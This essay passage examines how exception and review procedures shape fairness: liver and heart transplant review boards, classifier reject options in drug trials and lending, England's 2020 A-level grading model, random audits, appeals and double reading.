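Until 2019, each of 11 regions had its own board to judge these requests. In *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, Gish, Wong and colleagues examined first requests from 2005 to 2008 for conditions with no national guidelines. One region denied none of them, while another denied 45.3%. Differences in the patients' illnesses don't explain all of this, because denial rates for severe fluid build-up in the abdomen or chest alone ran from 24% to 80%, even without the region that denied nobody. Among patients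 whose requests were approved, 82% got a transplant, compared with 66% of those whose requests were denied. The benefit of approval didn't vary detectably between regions, so they conclude that the boards' differing standards caused part of the regional difference in transplants.

The gap was narrower but still wide in the year to June 2015, when regions approved between 75.8% and 93.5% of all requests (Prentice, 2017, *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board*). *Fair is fair* cites a study of almost 79,000 patients in which exception points were most common where livers were least scarce. This weakens one defence of such differences, that regions with few livers need to be more flexible.

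A national board took over in May 2019. According to Prentice, the system sends each request to five randomly chosen reviewers who specialise in that kind of case, and four must approve it. UNOS, the organisation that ran the transplant network, adds that the reviewers work anonymously and never judge their own hospital's patients. Requests that meet published criteria get a standard number of points without review. The old system raised many patients' exception scores every three months, while the new one ties them to the typical score at which nearby patients receive a liver. Some commenters objected that regions would lose the ability to respond to local problems, and the committee behind the plan replied that it intended this.

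*National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) compared the two years before the national board with two years starting in February 2020.

| | Regional boards | National board |
|---|---|---|
| First requests approved | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| First requests approved automatically | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Renewals approved automatically | 26.4% | 69.3% |
| Average time to a decision | 5.7 days | 4.1 days |
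| Adult transplants without an exception | 68.3% | 82.0% |

Exceptions also became less of an advantage. Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting rose from 49 to 71 among patients without an exception and fell from 70 to 57 among those with an exception for hepatocellular carcinoma, the main liver cancer. By 2024, 80.3% of adult recipients had no exception, according to Kwong, Lake and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*.

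The evidence that regional differences disappeared is less certain. Foutz doesn't give approval rates by region, but does give the share of transplants that went to patients with exceptions for conditions other than the main liver cancer. This share ranged from 11.3% to 22.7% across the regions before the change and from 4.1% to 8.3% afterwards. The gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 4, but the highest region still had twice the share of the lowest. Some of that difference may exist because patients differ between regions. The changes also can't all be attributed to the national board, because the rules for distributing livers between hospitals changed in February 2020 and the pandemic began a month later.

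A single scale is fair only if it ranks patients correctly. *Waitlist Outcomes for Exception and Non-exception Liver Transplant Candidates* reports that, under the new points, patients with the main type of liver cancer had about the same risk of dying or becoming too ill while waiting as patients without an exception. The risk was about 70% higher for patients with lung complications of cirrhosis and twice as high for those with bile duct cancer. When a rule misjudges a whole group that doctors can identify, it is better to change the rule than to make each patient depend on how well their doctor argues for an exception. The network changed the rule for women in July 2023, when it added sex to the MELD formula. Kwong and colleagues report that women's transplant rate is now close to men's, although women still die at a higher rate while waiting (15.0 per 100 patient-years, compared with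 12.4 for men).

### Results that have to be comparable

In research, making the same errors in every group can be better than making fewer errors. Suppose a trial gives a new drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. The drug has no effect, and the disease returns in 200 patients in each group. A program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads all the scans. In each group, it detects 180 of the real relapses and reports 40 false ones, for a total of 220. Both totals are 20 too high, but because they are equal, the trial correctly shows no difference between the groups.

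Suppose the program has a reject option. In each group, it declines 100 scans, 40 of which show a relapse, and passes them to the patients' own doctors, who know who got the drug and hope it works. If the doctors report 30 relapses in the drug group and 50 in the placebo group, the drug seems to have prevented 20 relapses. The doctors may have made fewer errors than the program would have, but their errors favour the drug.

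Uniform errors do make a real effect look smaller. If the drug really reduced relapses from 200 to 150, the program alone would report about 220 and 178, so the trial would find a reduction of 42 instead of 50. The researchers can make up for this by enrolling more patients, but doing so would only make them more confident in a false effect introduced by the doctors.

In a drug trial, the objection to a reject option no longer applies if one panel, unaware of who got the drug, reads all the declined scans from both groups. Leaving those scans out is unsafe because, if the drug causes swelling that makes scans harder to read, the program will decline more scans in the drug group, and the remaining patients in the two groups will no longer be comparable.

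Standardised tests depend on the same idea, because a university comparing two candidates' scores needs both to have done the same tasks and been marked in the same way. If a program marked most essays and passed the doubtful ones to each candidate's own teacher, a high score could mean a good essay or a lenient teacher. But a printed mathematics paper tests a blind candidate's sight as well as their mathematics, so a braille version makes the results more comparable. Such an exception is justified if it removes an obstacle that has nothing to do with mathematics.

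### Looking unusual on purpose

Suppose a lender's program refuses 1,000 applicants with high confidence, while loan officers approve 30% of the cases it passes to them. If one of the 1,000 leaves her employment history blank, the program's confidence may fall enough that it passes her case to an officer. If officers approve such cases at the same rate as the others, her chance of a loan rises from zero to 30%. If 400 of the 1,000 are passed on this way, the officers have 400 more files to read, and an applicant who really does have only six months of records waits longer.

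People have a reason to do this only if they can influence whether they count as unusual and the reviewer is more lenient than the rule. The lender could remove this incentive by requiring the missing information before anyone reviews the file. It could also check whether its officers approve people the program would have rightly refused.

American heart transplants show how strong the temptation to make exceptions can be. Adults waiting for a heart have one of six priority levels, and a hospital can request a higher one for a patient who doesn't meet the standard criteria. The patient moves up immediately, and a regional board reviews the request later. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, found that hospitals had made such requests for 11,508 of 30,369 patients since October 2018. The share of patients with a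 request ranged from 0% at some hospitals to 100% at others. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests.

The boards eventually denied at least one request for 913 patients, but 174 of them had already received a heart before the board got the form. Ahn and colleagues had records of the offers for 163 of those hearts. Without the exceptions, hospitals could have offered these hearts to 11,374 other patients first. Each heart could have gone to only one patient, so up to 163 people may have missed a transplant they should have had. Of the patients passed over, 1.4% died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks.

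These figures show that doctors overused exceptions, not that they were dishonest. Most patients would want their doctor to ask for everything that might help them. Earlier studies cited by Ahn and colleagues found that patients with exceptions were less likely to die while waiting than those who met the standard criteria, so the exceptions seem to have gone to many people who needed them less.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

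A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. In March 2020, the government cancelled them because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how it did this.

Teachers sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The grades were generous. If Ofqual had used them unchanged, the share of pupils' grades at the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Most teachers interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a pupil's grade would have depended partly on how generous their school was.

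Ofqual used a statistical model to predict how many pupils would get each grade in each subject at each school, based on the school's past results and any change in its pupils' earlier attainment. The teachers' ranking then determined who got which grade. Suppose 50 pupils take biology at a school where about 4 in 50 usually get an A*, and teachers award seven this year. If the pupils are no stronger than in previous years, the model predicts about four A*s, so the pupils ranked fifth to seventh get an A instead.

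The model gave more weight to teachers' grades if a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, taking past years into account. It left teachers' grades unchanged for the smallest groups, of about five or fewer. If a teacher at another school gave two A* grades in a class of five, both pupils kept them.

The exemption was statistically reasonable. Suppose 20% of a school's pupils usually get an A. In a group of 100, the model predicts 20 As, and the true number will nearly always be between 12 and 28. In a group of five, it predicts one A, but this is wrong 59% of the time, because there is a 33% chance that nobody deserves an A and a 26% chance that two or more pupils do. Ofqual was correct that no statistical model can reliably predict grades for such small groups. It also excluded schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject when it tested the model's accuracy on 2019 data, where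 the model was within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects.

So the reject rule was sensible, but the fallback was bad. The model could grade pupils too high or too low, while teachers mostly graded too high, so pupils in small classes could expect a better grade for the same work. The press reported at the time that the share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Classes tend to be small at private schools and large at the colleges. Class size may not explain the whole difference, but it clearly favoured private schools. Ofqual found no evidence of bias between demographic or socio-economic groups, but that doesn't address the complaint of a pupil who lost an A* because she was in a class of 50 instead of five.

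Ofqual could have kept the exemption for small classes and lowered their teachers' grades by the average amount by which teachers nationally had been too generous. But returning to the usual number of A* grades would have required removing more than two in five of them. Teachers had ranked only their own pupils, so there was no basis for choosing between pupils in different schools. Small classes would have been treated fairly on average, but some decisions about individual pupils would have been nearly arbitrary.

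Schools couldn't have exploited the exemption in 2020, because pupils had chosen their subjects long before anyone knew about it. If the exemption had continued for a second year, a teacher with five pupils would have known that nobody would adjust their grades, and a school could have advertised its small classes as a way to get better grades.

Pupils got their results on 13 August 2020. Four days later, the government decided to award the teachers' grades instead (*Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*, 2020), though pupils kept the model's grade if it was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Pupils in large classes now benefited from teachers' generosity as much as pupils in small ones. But at least 13.9% of grades were now A*, and pupils with cautious teachers had lost the protection that the model was meant to give them. Exams returned in 2022.

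### One published rule for exceptions

An organisation that needs exceptions can write down the criteria for them and apply those criteria to every case. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) lists nine diagnoses for which the liver transplant system does this. A patient who meets the criteria for one of them gets the standard points automatically, and the board considers only the remaining requests.

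Between July 2022 and July 2024, the board approved 84% of the 4,179 liver-cancer requests that fell outside the criteria. The patients it turned down had more aggressive cancers on average, with almost three times as much of a substance that tumours release into the blood. This suggests that the reviewers were responding to medical facts, though the doctor who makes this point in UPMC's article also chairs the committee that oversees liver allocation.

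A rule about exceptions has to bind the people who review them. The national board that reviews exception requests for children awaiting heart transplants has published guidance, but Harris, Bearl and Wright (2025), in *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board*, found that only 55% of requests followed it. The board approved 97% of those and 85% of the others. Some of the others were surely good cases, since no guidance covers everything. But hospitals have little reason to follow the guidance when 85% of the requests that don't follow it are approved.

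Publishing the criteria also shows people what to aim for, so the criteria should be facts that are hard to fake. A tumour's size on a scan is a good criterion, but "quality of life", one of the grounds hospitals gave the old regional boards, is a poor one because the judgement depends so much on how well the doctor writes.

### Random audits

A random audit gives some cases a second examination, chosen by lot, so nobody can get or avoid one by changing how a case looks. Suppose a hospital sends in 100 requests, ten of them unfounded, and an auditor examines ten at random. The auditor has a 67% chance of finding at least one unfounded request, but on average finds only one of the ten. Audits are therefore better at discouraging false claims than at correcting decisions. If the auditor checks one request in ten, and a hospital that is caught loses the benefit and pays a penalty, the penalty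 must be more than nine times the benefit to make unfounded requests not worthwhile.

Later audits also can't undo some decisions. Nobody can take back a transplanted heart, so Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests before patients move up the queue. Before the boards received the forms, 174 patients whose requests later failed got a heart, as did 2,833 whose requests later succeeded. For each transplant that an earlier review would have prevented, about 16 patients with an approved exception would have had to wait for the board, and some of them might have died. The forms took a median of three days to reach the boards, so sending them faster should be the first improvement.

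### Appeals after a uniform decision

Another design puts everyone through the same procedure and lets people challenge the result. An appeal can correct an error the classifier made with high confidence, which a reject option can't, and it gives a public body a way to meet its legal duty to listen. But people appeal when they know how and have the time, and they aren't always the ones whose cases the procedure got wrong.

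Appeals can also turn into a search for lenient reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of approving a borderline liver request, independently of the others. There is a 34% chance that at least four of five reviewers will approve it. If the hospital can try again with five new reviewers, its chance of getting that approval at least once rises to 56%, even with no new facts about the patient.

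The liver board prevents this by sending an appeal back to the same five reviewers. Prentice explains that they can see whether the hospital has supplied the information they asked for. After that, the hospital can appeal to a team of nine and finally to the national committee. It can also skip the appeal and file a new request. Foutz counted 685 new requests after a denial in the national board's two years, and 56% of them succeeded. Many of those patients may have become sicker or had better evidence by then. If the original reviewers also handled new requests for the same patient, hospitals would have less to gain from simply trying again.

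### A second reader for everyone

Double reading in breast screening gives every case two opinions, so nobody has to predict which cases need the second one. Similarly, the liver board gives five votes to every request that doesn't qualify automatically. Under the same assumptions as before, requiring four of the five votes separates strong requests from weak ones better than a single reviewer would.

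| Chance that one reviewer approves | Chance that at least four of five approve |
|---|---|
| 40% | 9% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 90% | 92% |

The vote also makes a patient less dependent on one reviewer's strictness. It doesn't help if all five share the same mistaken belief, and it takes five times as much work. The board can manage this workload because it handles a few thousand requests a year and the published criteria remove many of the easy ones.

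A second reader for every scan is worth the cost when nobody can tell in advance which scans the first reader will misread. The case for one is weaker in a screening programme with hundreds of thousands of scans, because the Norwegian data suggest that second readings of low-risk scans find very few additional cancers.
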